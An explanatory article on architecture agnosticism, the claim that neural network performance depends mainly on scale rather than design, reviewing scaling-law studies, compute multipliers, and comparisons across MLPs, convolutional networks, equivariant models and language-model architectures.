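# Architecture agnosticism: the claim that scale matters far more than architecture

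## The claim, its origin in the 2020 scaling laws, and how to test it

Architecture agnosticism is the view that a neural network's performance depends mainly on its size, its training data and the computation used to train it, and only slightly on its design. The phrase is not an established technical term. Two works from 2020 gave the view its present form. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) measured how the errors of language models fall as the models grow. A few months later, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued from results like these in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that simple networks become more and more intelligent as they get larger. If design counts for little, forecasters can project progress in AI from budgets for chips and data; otherwise, they also have to guess at future inventions.

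### Networks, loss and inductive bias

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters over a large set of examples to improve the network's predictions. The loss is the average error of those predictions on data the network has not seen, so lower is better. A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat, and a loss of 2.3 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in ten. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) that training takes. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute.

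A network's architecture is its design: which operations it applies and how they connect. Four designs matter most for this debate.

- A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a plain stack of fully connected layers, in which every number in one layer feeds every number in the next.
- A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, so a pattern it can detect in one corner it can detect anywhere.
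- An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size memory of what came before.
- A Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses an operation called attention, which lets each token draw directly on earlier ones.

These designs differ in their inductive bias, the assumptions about the data that are built into a design. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a cat is a cat wherever it sits in the picture. An MLP has almost no such assumptions and has to learn these regularities from examples. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay drawn mostly from practical experience of training models, argues that a good assumption helps a small model with little data, because the model cannot learn the whole structure by itself. It adds that no hand-made assumption fits real data perfectly, so a design with fewer assumptions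 should do better given enough data and compute. The essay treats convolutions as a special case because their bias, though strong, matches the way images and sounds arise in the physical world.

The best-known evidence for architecture agnosticism is about model shape, which is narrower than architecture. Shape means the proportions of a single architecture, such as its depth (the number of layers), its width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) and its number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation).

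### The 2020 scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. They found that loss follows a power law in each component of scale, meaning that every doubling of that component multiplies the loss by the same factor. Their three fits were:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, for N parameters, with ample data and training

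L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, for D tokens of data, with a large model

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, for compute C, spent on a model of the best size for that budget

Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs. The parameter count N excludes the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, because the trend was cleaner without them.

The exponents are small, and much of the later argument depends on that. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times (2^20) the compute, if the law held that far. The law cannot hold forever, because text is not perfectly predictable and some loss would remain even with unlimited parameters, data and compute.

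For the shape experiment, Kaplan and colleagues held the number of non-embedding parameters fixed and varied one proportion at a time. Changing the number of attention heads required no other adjustment. When they added layers, they narrowed the model to keep its size the same. They also adjusted the model's width when they varied the inner width of the feed-forward layers, the small MLPs between attention operations. Across a wide range of shapes, the loss changed by only a few percent. For example, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1600.

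One can check that these two models really are about the same size. In a standard Transformer each layer holds four attention matrices with width² parameters each, and two feed-forward matrices with 4 × width² each. That makes 12 × width² per layer, so

N = 12 × layers × width².

The shallow model has 12 × 6 × 4288² ≈ 1.32 billion parameters, and the deep one has 12 × 48 × 1600² ≈ 1.47 billion. The shallow model is 10% smaller, which by the parameter law should raise its loss by about 0.8%. Kaplan and colleagues used that law to correct for such differences. The two models' ratios of width to depth differ by a factor of more than twenty. Only models with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, deviated far from the common trend.

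So shape has little effect on loss, but because the exponents are small, even a small difference in loss takes many more parameters or much more compute to remove. Suppose the shallow model's loss is 3% too high. Removing the excess by adding parameters would take 1.03^(1/0.076) ≈ 1.5 times as many, and removing it by adding compute would take 1.03^(1/0.050) ≈ 1.8 times as much. On a training run that costs $100 million, that is another $80 million. The 3% is also larger than the noise between runs. The parameter law predicts a loss of about 2.3 nats for a model of this size, so 3% is 0.07 nats, whereas Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs with different random starting points at roughly 0.02. "Within 3%" is an upper limit, and the pair is an extreme one. Still, judging whether shape matters requires converting the gap in loss into compute.

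All the models in the experiment were Transformers, so it also provides no evidence about how whole designs compare. When the same team trained LSTMs, the LSTMs did worse than the Transformers on tokens late in a passage.

### Later work on the fits and on shape

The figures of 1.5 and 1.8 hold only under the 2020 fits, which later researchers revised. Hoffmann and colleagues published a different set of laws in 2022, in what people in the field call the Chinchilla study. Their formula adds separate terms for parameters p and tokens T to an explicit floor:

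L(p, T) = A / p^α + B / T^β + ε,

where ε is the irreducible loss. The practical advice changed as well. Kaplan and colleagues had the best model size growing as compute to the power 0.73, so that ten times the compute called for a model more than five times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues put the power near 0.5, which calls for a model about three times as large and much more data. Two groups traced most of this discrepancy in 2024 to the decision to leave out embedding parameters, according to McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*.

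*Gemstones* revisited the effect of shape with far more data, training 22 Transformers of 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Their widths ranged from 256 to 3072 and their depths from 3 to 80 layers. In the first version of the paper, McLeish and colleagues calculated how much more compute each shape needs than the best shapes to reach a given loss. The least efficient shapes needed about 1.5 times as many FLOPs, similar to the 1.8 derived above. They needed more than three times as many GPU-hours, which measure how long the chips are busy.

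The final version emphasizes depth. For a given number of FLOPs, deeper models reached a lower loss, and at about a billion parameters they also scored higher on benchmarks. For a given number of GPU-hours, wider models did better. McLeish and colleagues think this reversal probably comes from their training setup, which split the work within layers across chips but did not place different layers on different chips. A shape that needs fewer FLOPs to reach a given loss can therefore take more GPU-hours, and the ranking of shapes may change with the software.

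How the best shape changes with scale remains unsettled. Kaplan and colleagues held that the ratio of width to depth should stay roughly fixed as models grow. In the first *Gemstones* fit, the best ratio rose slowly with compute, towards wider models. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models become relatively deeper as they grow. The study trained 152 shapes at twelve fixed sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. In its fit, the preferred depth grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Since parameters grow as depth times width squared, width grows only as the power 0.27. These models are tiny by current standards and read text byte by byte, so the trend may not carry over to large ones. Differences in setup could also explain the disagreement. If loss hardly changes near the best shape, as all this work suggests,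 even small differences will move the apparent optimum a long way.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

Branwen's essay makes a much bigger claim than the scaling laws do. Branwen wrote it in response to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and Branwen regarded its design as already obsolete. Yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had built in a mechanism for this. Branwen's explanation was that shortcuts eventually stop working for a large network trained on varied enough data. The network can get by on memorising sums for a while, but at some point learning arithmetic becomes the simplest way to predict all the arithmetic on the internet.

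Branwen drew from this what the essay calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which says that "once we find a scalable architecture like self-attention or convolutions", we can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. The hypothesis is not fully agnostic about architecture, because somebody has to find a scalable one first. And if "scalable" just means "gets better with scale", the hypothesis is true by definition, so the term needs an independent definition.

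*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that an architecture must meet strict requirements in practice, even though a two-layer MLP can in theory represent any function if it is wide enough. The numbers passing through the network must neither explode nor fade as it gets deeper and wider, and the training signal must reach most of the parameters. The design must also build complex features out of simpler ones, which an enormously wide two-layer network does very inefficiently. On this account, the Transformer may be the first of a whole class of designs that meet these requirements, and one of the simplest. The choice among them would then matter little, although finding a design that qualifies is hard.

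Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen leans further towards treating architecture as unimportant, writing that fully connected networks "work surprisingly well for many tasks" and that "even RNNs probably would've worked" in place of Transformers (RNNs are recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM). Branwen suggests that the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency, perhaps no more than a better fit to present-day chips. But a more efficient architecture achieves more with the same compute, so Branwen concedes more to design here than the tone suggests.

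Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws, still holds a version of the view. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that clever techniques matter little and listed seven things that do matter: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items about normalisation and numerical stability, which are the only ones that involve architecture.

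Patel paraphrased the computer scientist Rich Sutton's doubts about language models to Amodei, saying that a system with the core of human learning would not need so much data, so perhaps the industry is scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that there is a real puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and no human encounters trillions of words. He tentatively answered that evolution gives people many of their priors, while a language model starts from random numbers. This answer attributes the gap to inductive bias, so it leaves room for a design that needs far less data. Amodei guessed that the puzzle does not matter in practice, because the existing approach keeps improving.

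### Three readings

People who say that architecture hardly matters may mean different things. The most modest claim is that, within one architecture and away from extremes, a model's shape changes the loss by only a few percent. The evidence above supports this claim, subject to the warning about cost.

The weak reading extends the claim to whole designs. On this reading, different designs share a scaling exponent and differ only in the height of their loss curves, so a better design would save the same proportion of compute, possibly a large one, at every scale. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) gave early support for this reading. The team, at Baidu, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data whose sizes spanned a factor of a hundred to a thousand. The exponent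 varied between kinds of task, with magnitudes from 0.07 to 0.35, but within one kind of task, better designs lowered the curve without changing its steepness. The result does not prove the weak reading, because these exponents relate error to the amount of data, not compute, and the designs date from before Transformers took over.

On the strong reading, any flexible design does about as well as any other at large scale, where "flexible" means able to represent what the data require and stable enough to train. A related idea, often held alongside this one, is that less inductive bias is better when there is a lot of compute. *Scaling MLPs*, a study of image recognition, describes this idea as a "narrative" that arose after Transformers beat convolutional networks on very large image datasets. Strictly speaking, it is a preference about design, since it favours general architectures over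 specialised ones.

Branwen uses the same two adjectives differently. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the "weak" version is the belief that general intelligence needs many separate modules, which researchers must invent one by one and can then scale. Branwen attributes this belief to the AI company DeepMind.

### The compute multiplier

A single quantity separates these readings: the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute one design needs than another to reach the same loss. Suppose designs A and B train on the same data. Write their losses as

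L_A = E + K_A × C^(-a) and L_B = E + K_B × C^(-b).

E is the irreducible loss, which both designs share because it comes from the unpredictability of the data. The scaling coefficients K_A and K_B set the height of each curve, and the scaling exponents a and b set how fast each curve falls.

Let A train with compute C, and let C' be the compute that B needs to match it. Setting the two losses equal removes E and leaves

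K_B × C'^(-b) = K_A × C^(-a).

Solving for C' and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

C' / C = (K_B / K_A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b - 1).

If a = b, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant, as the weak reading requires. If a is larger than b, the multiplier grows without limit as compute grows. If a is smaller than b, the multiplier shrinks, and B eventually overtakes A. The strong reading requires a multiplier close to 1 at large scale for every flexible design.

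A small difference in exponents has a large effect on the multiplier as compute grows. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.08, the multiplier grows as C^0.25, so ten thousand times the compute makes it ten times larger. The table below shows this for a design B that needs twice A's compute when A trains with 10^20 FLOPs.

| Compute for A (FLOPs) | Multiplier for B if a = b | Multiplier for B if a = 0.10, b = 0.08 |
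|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2 | 2 |
| 10^22 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 10^24 | 2 | 20 |

A researcher who compared the two designs only at 10^20 FLOPs would see the same twofold advantage in both cases. A proper test therefore needs several training runs of each design over a wide range of compute. Even over a hundredfold range, the ratio between the two designs' reducible losses (the parts above E) changes by only about 10% if the exponents are 0.10 and 0.08.

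Fitted exponents can also change a lot with the data used to fit them. When McLeish and colleagues refitted one of their own laws, for how the best model size grows with compute, the exponent was 0.46 using all their checkpoints and 0.80 using only those from after 120 billion tokens of training. This exponent is different from a and b, but the same caution applies to them, so a comparison of designs means little unless both had the same data, equally careful tuning and the same fitting method.

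The shared floor, E, is also an assumption. A design's loss may level off above E if it cannot use some of the information in its input, for example because its memory is too small to hold a long passage. No amount of compute can then bring its loss below that level, so the multiplier for any lower loss is infinite.

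## Image recognition with little built-in structure: MLP-Mixer and scaled MLPs

Image recognition is a good test of the strong reading because researchers know a lot about the structure of images and can remove assumptions about that structure from a network one at a time. If any flexible design does about as well as any other at large scale, a network without built-in assumptions about images should catch up with one designed for them.

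### What each design assumes about images

A convolution builds in its two assumptions through its weights. Each output depends only on a small window of the image (locality), and every window uses the same weights (weight sharing). *Scaling MLPs*, by Gregor Bachmann and colleagues at ETH Zürich, illustrates this with a 2 × 2 filter on an image two pixels high and three wide. The filter fits in two positions, so it gives two outputs. Written as a fully connected layer, its weights on the six pixels are

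output 1: f1, f2, 0, f3, f4, 0

output 2: 0, f1, f2, 0, f3, f4

A fully connected layer of this size has twelve free weights. The convolution fixes four of them at zero and makes the other eight share four values. An MLP has to learn the zeros and the repetitions from data, and it learns each feature separately at every position. For an image N pixels on a side, it therefore needs on the order of N² times as many examples as a convolutional network, according to *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024).

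A vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. It applies the same weights to every patch, so it keeps weight sharing. It also keeps locality within a patch, because it processes those pixels together. Attention can then connect any patch with any other.

Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, kept the patches but replaced attention with MLPs. Their network stores an image as a table with one row per patch and one column per channel, where the channels are the numbers that describe a patch. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 rows. Each layer applies the same MLP to every column, which mixes information between patches, and a second shared MLP to every row, which mixes the channels within a patch. Tolstikhin and colleagues note that the network can be viewed as a very special convolutional network.

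A plain MLP flattens the image into a list of pixels, without dividing it into patches, and gives each pixel its own weights. These weights start out random and favour no particular order, so the MLP would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels in the same way in every image.

Tolstikhin and colleagues ran this shuffling test on MLP-Mixer and on a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. Rearranging the patches, and the pixels within each patch, didn't affect MLP-Mixer's accuracy but badly reduced the ResNet's. Shuffling pixels across the whole image cut MLP-Mixer's accuracy by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%. MLP-Mixer therefore has less built-in structure than a convolutional network, but much more than a plain MLP.

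Weight sharing seems to matter more than locality. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, removed locality by giving a Transformer single pixels as tokens. On low-resolution versions of ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, their large model scored 76.9%, against 75.6% with 2 × 2 patches, though the single-pixel model processed four times as many tokens and so the two did not use equal compute. But shuffling the pixels of full-size images before cutting 16 × 16 patches lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 57.6%. They suspect that the shuffle also undermines weight sharing, because the same weights then apply to unrelated collections of pixels.

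### MLP-Mixer with more training data

Tolstikhin and colleagues trained their models on image collections of different sizes. The largest was JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of 300 million labelled images. If a model was first trained on a collection other than ImageNet, they then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The table gives the models' ImageNet accuracy in percent, alongside results they took from other work.

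| Training images | MLP-Mixer | Vision Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 76.4 | 79.7 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 84.2 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| JFT-300M, 300 million | 87.9 | 88.6 | 89.2 |

The models in the table differ in size, image resolution and training compute. When MLP-Mixer and the vision Transformer are compared at the same size and resolution, the Transformer's lead shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.6 and then to 0.8 as the training data grows. MLP-Mixer made 18% more errors than the Transformer when trained on the smallest dataset but only 6% more when trained on the largest, so the gap didn't narrow just because both models were nearing 100% accuracy.

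To separate the effect of more data from that of more training, Tolstikhin and colleagues also trained models on 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of JFT-300M for the same number of steps. On the smallest subset, MLP-Mixer overfitted more than the ResNet, learning peculiarities of its training images that did not carry over to new ones. With more data, the ResNet levelled off while the larger MLP-Mixers kept improving.

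The largest MLP-Mixer also took less than half as many core-days to train on Google's TPU-v3 chips as the largest vision Transformer (1,010 against 2,300), so its slightly lower accuracy does not imply a large compute multiplier. These results support the strong reading for designs that share weights across patches, but provide no evidence about other designs.

### Convolutional networks against vision Transformers

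The ResNet's plateau fits a common belief that convolutional networks scale worse than Transformers. Smith, Brock and colleagues (*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, 2023) argued that this belief rests on comparisons with old convolutional designs. They trained NFNets, a newer family of convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images. Their best model reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4% with extra augmentation during fine-tuning.

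For the Transformers, Smith and colleagues used published accuracies and estimated how many core-hours the training would take on the same chips. One model had reached 90.2% at an estimated 120,000 core-hours, another 90.3% at 130,000, and the largest 90.45% at 280,000. The compute multiplier between the two families is therefore close to 1 at this scale. But the Transformers had trained on a slightly different dataset, and which design needs fewer core-hours depends on the chip. The NFNets were optimised for TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, the NFNet would need about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently leaving out the thousands), against 210,000 for the Transformer that scored 90.2%.

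Training methods can distort such comparisons too. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that gradually modernising a standard ResNet, guided by the design of Transformers, produced a purely convolutional network that competed well with them. Combining convolution and attention may be better still. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports 90.88% for a hybrid that used 1.5 times less computation than a Transformer that scored 90.45%. Convolutions remain in use. The *DINOv3* (2025) family of image models includes both vision Transformers and convolutional networks, all distilled from (trained to imitate) one model with 7 billion parameters.

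Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and passes training signals stably through its layers. A plain MLP with normalisation arguably meets both conditions, so it should do well too.

### Plain MLPs at larger scale

Bachmann and colleagues tested plain MLPs on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They added normalisation and skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, but no patches or weight sharing. Trained from scratch on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, their best MLP reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for a ResNet18, a small convolutional network. On ImageNet the gap was much wider, at 31.7% against 69.7%, though the ResNet18 had the advantage of full-resolution images.

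They then pre-trained MLPs on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k. After fine-tuning, a model with 124 million parameters scored 94.2% on CIFAR10, and 95.5% when they averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image. Bachmann and colleagues infer that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. But this MLP was trained on about 240 times as many images as the ResNet18, which trained only on CIFAR10's 50,000, so the result doesn't show that a plain MLP can score this well with similar resources.

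ImageNet remained difficult for the same MLP, which scored 43.3%, or 51.5% with the crops. Both scores were far below that of the ResNet18 trained on ImageNet alone. Objects in ImageNet photographs are often off-centre, and Bachmann and colleagues take the gain from cropping as a sign that MLPs struggle to locate them. Sharing weights across positions helps with this. Bachmann and colleagues also suspect that MLPs struggle to distinguish similar categories, and that the low resolution makes this worse.

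The error of the MLPs fell as a power law in compute, with exponents of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.35 in different tests. That alone is weak evidence that they will catch up, since good and bad designs both tend to follow power laws. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), for example, the errors of a fully connected network, a ResNet18 and a vision Transformer all followed power laws as the dataset grew. Bachmann and colleagues fitted no convolutional network under the same conditions, so nobody can calculate a compute multiplier from their curves.

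"Scaling MLPs" measured how best to spend additional compute, C. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.35 and the best number of images as C^0.65, so ten times the compute called for about 2.2 times the parameters and 4.5 times the images. For Transformers on text, Hoffmann and colleagues had found that parameters and data should grow roughly equally, by about 3.2 times each. An MLP needs the additional images to learn the structure that is built into a convolution, which becomes a serious problem if labelled images run out before compute does.

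Bachmann and colleagues say that their experiments, all run on a single GPU, were too small to test the hypothesis that less inductive bias is better at large scale, which is stronger than their own conclusion. They expect that a test would take billions of images and thousands of chips. Pre-training their largest model took only about 7 × 10^18 FLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per image.

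### Augmentation as a substitute for built-in structure

Even the more modest conclusion depends on data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images. Bachmann and colleagues used flips, crops and MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Pre-training with augmentation raised the accuracy of a smaller MLP, with 74 million parameters, from 69.9% to 91.5% on CIFAR10 and from 15.2% to 38.7% on ImageNet. Without augmentation, an MLP pre-trained on 12 million images did worse on CIFAR10 than one trained from scratch on 50,000 images with augmentation.

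Bachmann and colleagues say that augmentation gives the model inductive bias indirectly. A random crop moves the object but keeps its label, so the MLP learns that position does not matter, which the people who chose the crops already knew. Crops and flips also make sense only when the pixels are in their proper order, so pixel order matters when training an MLP with them. Augmentation moves knowledge about images from the architecture into the training data, and the MLP uses compute to learn it. Some of the gain may have another source, since MixUp also discourages overfitting in ways that have little to do with the layout of an image.

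*Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) presents a way to gradually raise or lower the inductive bias of an MLP, and suggests that an intermediate amount may work best at moderate compute. Its experiments were also small.

### Whether built-in symmetry changes the exponent

None of these image studies fitted comparable compute curves for designs with and without built-in structure. Researchers have fitted such curves for physical problems, where the structure is an exact symmetry. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network with this property built in is called equivariant, and other networks have to learn it.

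Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard Transformer with an equivariant one. Both had to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects, using between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOPs of training compute. The fitted losses were

standard: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The 95% intervals for the two exponents overlap (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so the experiment provides no good evidence that symmetry changed the slope. Symmetry did lower the curve, roughly halving the loss throughout. The weak reading predicts this, but the reduction in compute is large. The fits imply that the non-equivariant model needs about 21 times as much compute to match an equivariant model that uses 10^16 FLOPs, and about 9 times as much at 10^19. This decline may not be real, since the intervals overlap.

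A multiplier in FLOPs may also overstate the equivariant model's practical advantage. Brehmer and colleagues found that models with the same theoretical FLOP count could differ tenfold in training time, and their equivariant software used the chips less efficiently. Training on rotated and shifted copies of the data closed the gap for the standard model when data were scarce and it trained for thousands of passes. The copies made no difference when every example was new, so the equivariant model kept its advantage in compute.

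Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) got a very different result in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four designs to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples.

| Design | How it handles rotation | Compute exponent | Fall in loss from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Learns it from data | 0.142 | 28% |
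| EGNN | Uses vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Uses more complex geometric objects that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

Here the exponent changes, which contradicts the weak reading. The multiplier between eSEN and the plain network grows as C^(0.403/0.142 − 1), or about seventyfold for every tenfold increase in eSEN's compute. Adding rotated copies to the plain network's training left its exponent unchanged and increased the compute needed for each example.

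However, the four designs differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC lets a single message between atoms depend on four atoms at once. Better evidence comes from within eSEN, where using more complex geometric objects also improved the exponent. All the models had to fit on one 40 GB chip, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard Transformers because these were unstable on this task. The plain network may therefore poorly represent designs without built-in rotation.

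A later result makes that more likely. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a network called PET, which processes each atom's neighbourhood with a Transformer and has to learn rotation from data. On a benchmark for discovering stable materials, PET had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.924, and eSEN had 0.925. On a set of molecular tests, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. PET trained for three times as many passes through the molecular data, but each pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was about the same. They didn't fit scaling exponents, so eSEN could still do better with more compute. But not every network without built-in rotation has a disadvantage as steep as the one Ngo and Ravanbakhsh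 measured.

PET still has other symmetries built in, and Bigi and colleagues roughly estimate which ones a network could learn instead. They count the altered copies of an example needed to cover each symmetry finely enough. Rotations of an atom's surroundings need about 20,000 copies, which is feasible when a large dataset already contains similar surroundings at many angles. Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms would need 30! copies, or about 10^32, so practically every modern design builds that symmetry in. By the same reasoning, a 64 × 64 pixel image has at most a few thousand distinct shifts, which may be why random crops help plain MLPs so much.

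## Language models of different designs compared at several sizes

Language models allow a more direct test of the weak reading, because several teams have trained different designs on the same text at several sizes. If it is right, the compute multiplier between two designs should stay about the same as both grow.

### Ten designs with one training recipe

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained about 100 models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They trained each model for about 524,000 steps on the same English web text, then fine-tuned it for 100,000 steps on question answering and other language understanding tasks.

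Each design has its own straight line, fitted to the pre-training loss against the logarithm of the FLOPs in one pass through the model. The slope is the fall in loss for a tenfold increase in FLOPs, so it is not a scaling exponent.

| Design | Difference from a standard Transformer | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.54 |
| Gated Transformer | Feed-forward layers multiply two sets of signals together | 0.49 |
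| MLP-Mixer | MLPs replace attention in the part that reads the input | 0.32 |
| Performer | A cheaper approximation replaces attention | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | Each token uses only some of the parameters | 0.23 |

The Transformer's loss fell by 8.4% from the base size (about 220 million parameters) to the large size (about 740 million), while the Performer's fell by 2.7%.

The designs' rankings changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

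Good pre-training scores also failed to carry over to tasks. The largest MLP-Mixer had the same loss as the large Transformer, 1.61, but scored 58.9 on the SuperGLUE language tests, compared with 78.3 for the Transformer. As ALBERT, a design that reuses the same parameters in every layer, grew, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its score on the SQuAD question-answering test fell from 77.1 to 27.3. Tay and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks require a model to relate separate parts of its input, which convolutions do poorly. A compute multiplier based on loss can therefore miss large differences in task performance.

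The slopes are weak evidence. They come from lines through three to five main sizes per design, without error bars, and the training was not compute-optimal for each design. Fitting a line to the paper's main results gives the published slope of 0.54 for the Transformer, but the slopes for the Performer (0.49) and Switch (0.36) differ from the published ones, possibly because the published fits included other models. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled their largest Switch model badly, and leaving it out raises the Switch slope to 0.50.

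The slope also depends on which sizes go into the fit, because loss falls more slowly as models grow. Over the four sizes MLP-Mixer and the Transformer share, MLP-Mixer's slope is 0.46 and the Transformer's is 0.41, which reverses their order in the table.

Compute multipliers are more informative. Since every model trained for the same number of steps, the FLOPs in one pass can stand in for training compute. Interpolating between the Transformer's results then gives these rough figures:

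- To match the gated Transformer, the standard one needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute at the four smaller sizes and about the same amount at the largest.
- To match Switch, the Transformer needs 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 times as much at successive sizes, but only 0.7 times as much at the largest, where Switch was badly scaled.
- The Performer needs 2.7 times as much as the Transformer at the small size, 4.9 times at base and 13 times at large.

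Small changes to the Transformer barely affected how it scaled, which supports the weak reading. The Performer's growing disadvantage counts against that reading, although a training recipe tuned for the Performer might have narrowed the gap. Tay and colleagues advised caution about spending heavily on designs that drastically change attention. But mixture of experts, which Switch uses, and linear-time attention, which the Performer uses, both became common in later models.

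### Mixture of experts

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Adding experts gives the model more parameters without adding much computation per token.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group (2025) directly measured the multiplier between dense models and mixtures of experts. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out, separately for each design, how the best learning rate, batch size and balance between model size and data change with compute. This answers one of the main objections to the 2022 comparison.

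The multiplier depended most on the activation ratio, the share of experts that each token uses. At a fixed amount of computation per token, a lower ratio always gave a lower loss, down to the lowest ratio tested, 0.8%. The multiplier also grew with compute in every configuration. For an activation ratio of 3.1%, the fitted formula implies that the multiplier rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. A difference of only about 10% between the two designs' scaling exponents would produce that growth.

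Tian and colleagues took these measurements at roughly 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and predicted a multiplier of more than 7 at 10^22. To check, they used the same trillion tokens to train a mixture of experts called Ling-mini-beta, which uses 0.85 billion parameters per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Ling-mini-beta ended with a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, using about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the multiplier at that scale, but one pair of models isn't enough to confirm how fast it grows.

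A defender of architecture agnosticism could attribute the gain to scale, with some justification, because scale includes the number of parameters and Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion in total, nearly three times as many as the dense model. But a dense model of that size would need about twenty times Ling-mini-beta's compute for each token. Ling-mini-beta's design avoids that extra compute, although the additional parameters still take up memory, which a multiplier in FLOPs doesn't measure.

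### Linear-time attention and hybrid models

Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear-time attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it after each token, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Gated DeltaNet, a recent layer of this kind, stores its state as a table that links keys to values. For each new token, the layer fades the old contents a little, partly erases what the table held under that token's key, and writes in the new value. It reads from the table by multiplying the state by a query. Merrill, Li and colleagues calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) that such a layer in their model needs about 1 MiB for its state, while a standard attention layer needs 512 MiB for a text of 32,000 tokens.

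A fixed-size state cannot hold everything a model has read, which limits recall. In a synthetic test by Merrill and colleagues, models had to retrieve one entry from a list of 128 bits. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers was right 68% of the time, a Transformer 96% and a hybrid model 100%. When the task was to follow a sequence of 128 updates, the Transformer was right only 23% of the time, while the other two models were always right.

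Models with similar average loss can differ in recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models with different proportions of linear-time and full attention. Language-modelling performance stayed stable, but recall improved markedly with more full attention. The study recommends three to six linear-time layers for each full-attention layer. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted curves of loss against compute, and hybrids consistently outperformed pure attention. Seven linear-time layers for each attention layer worked well at high compute budgets.

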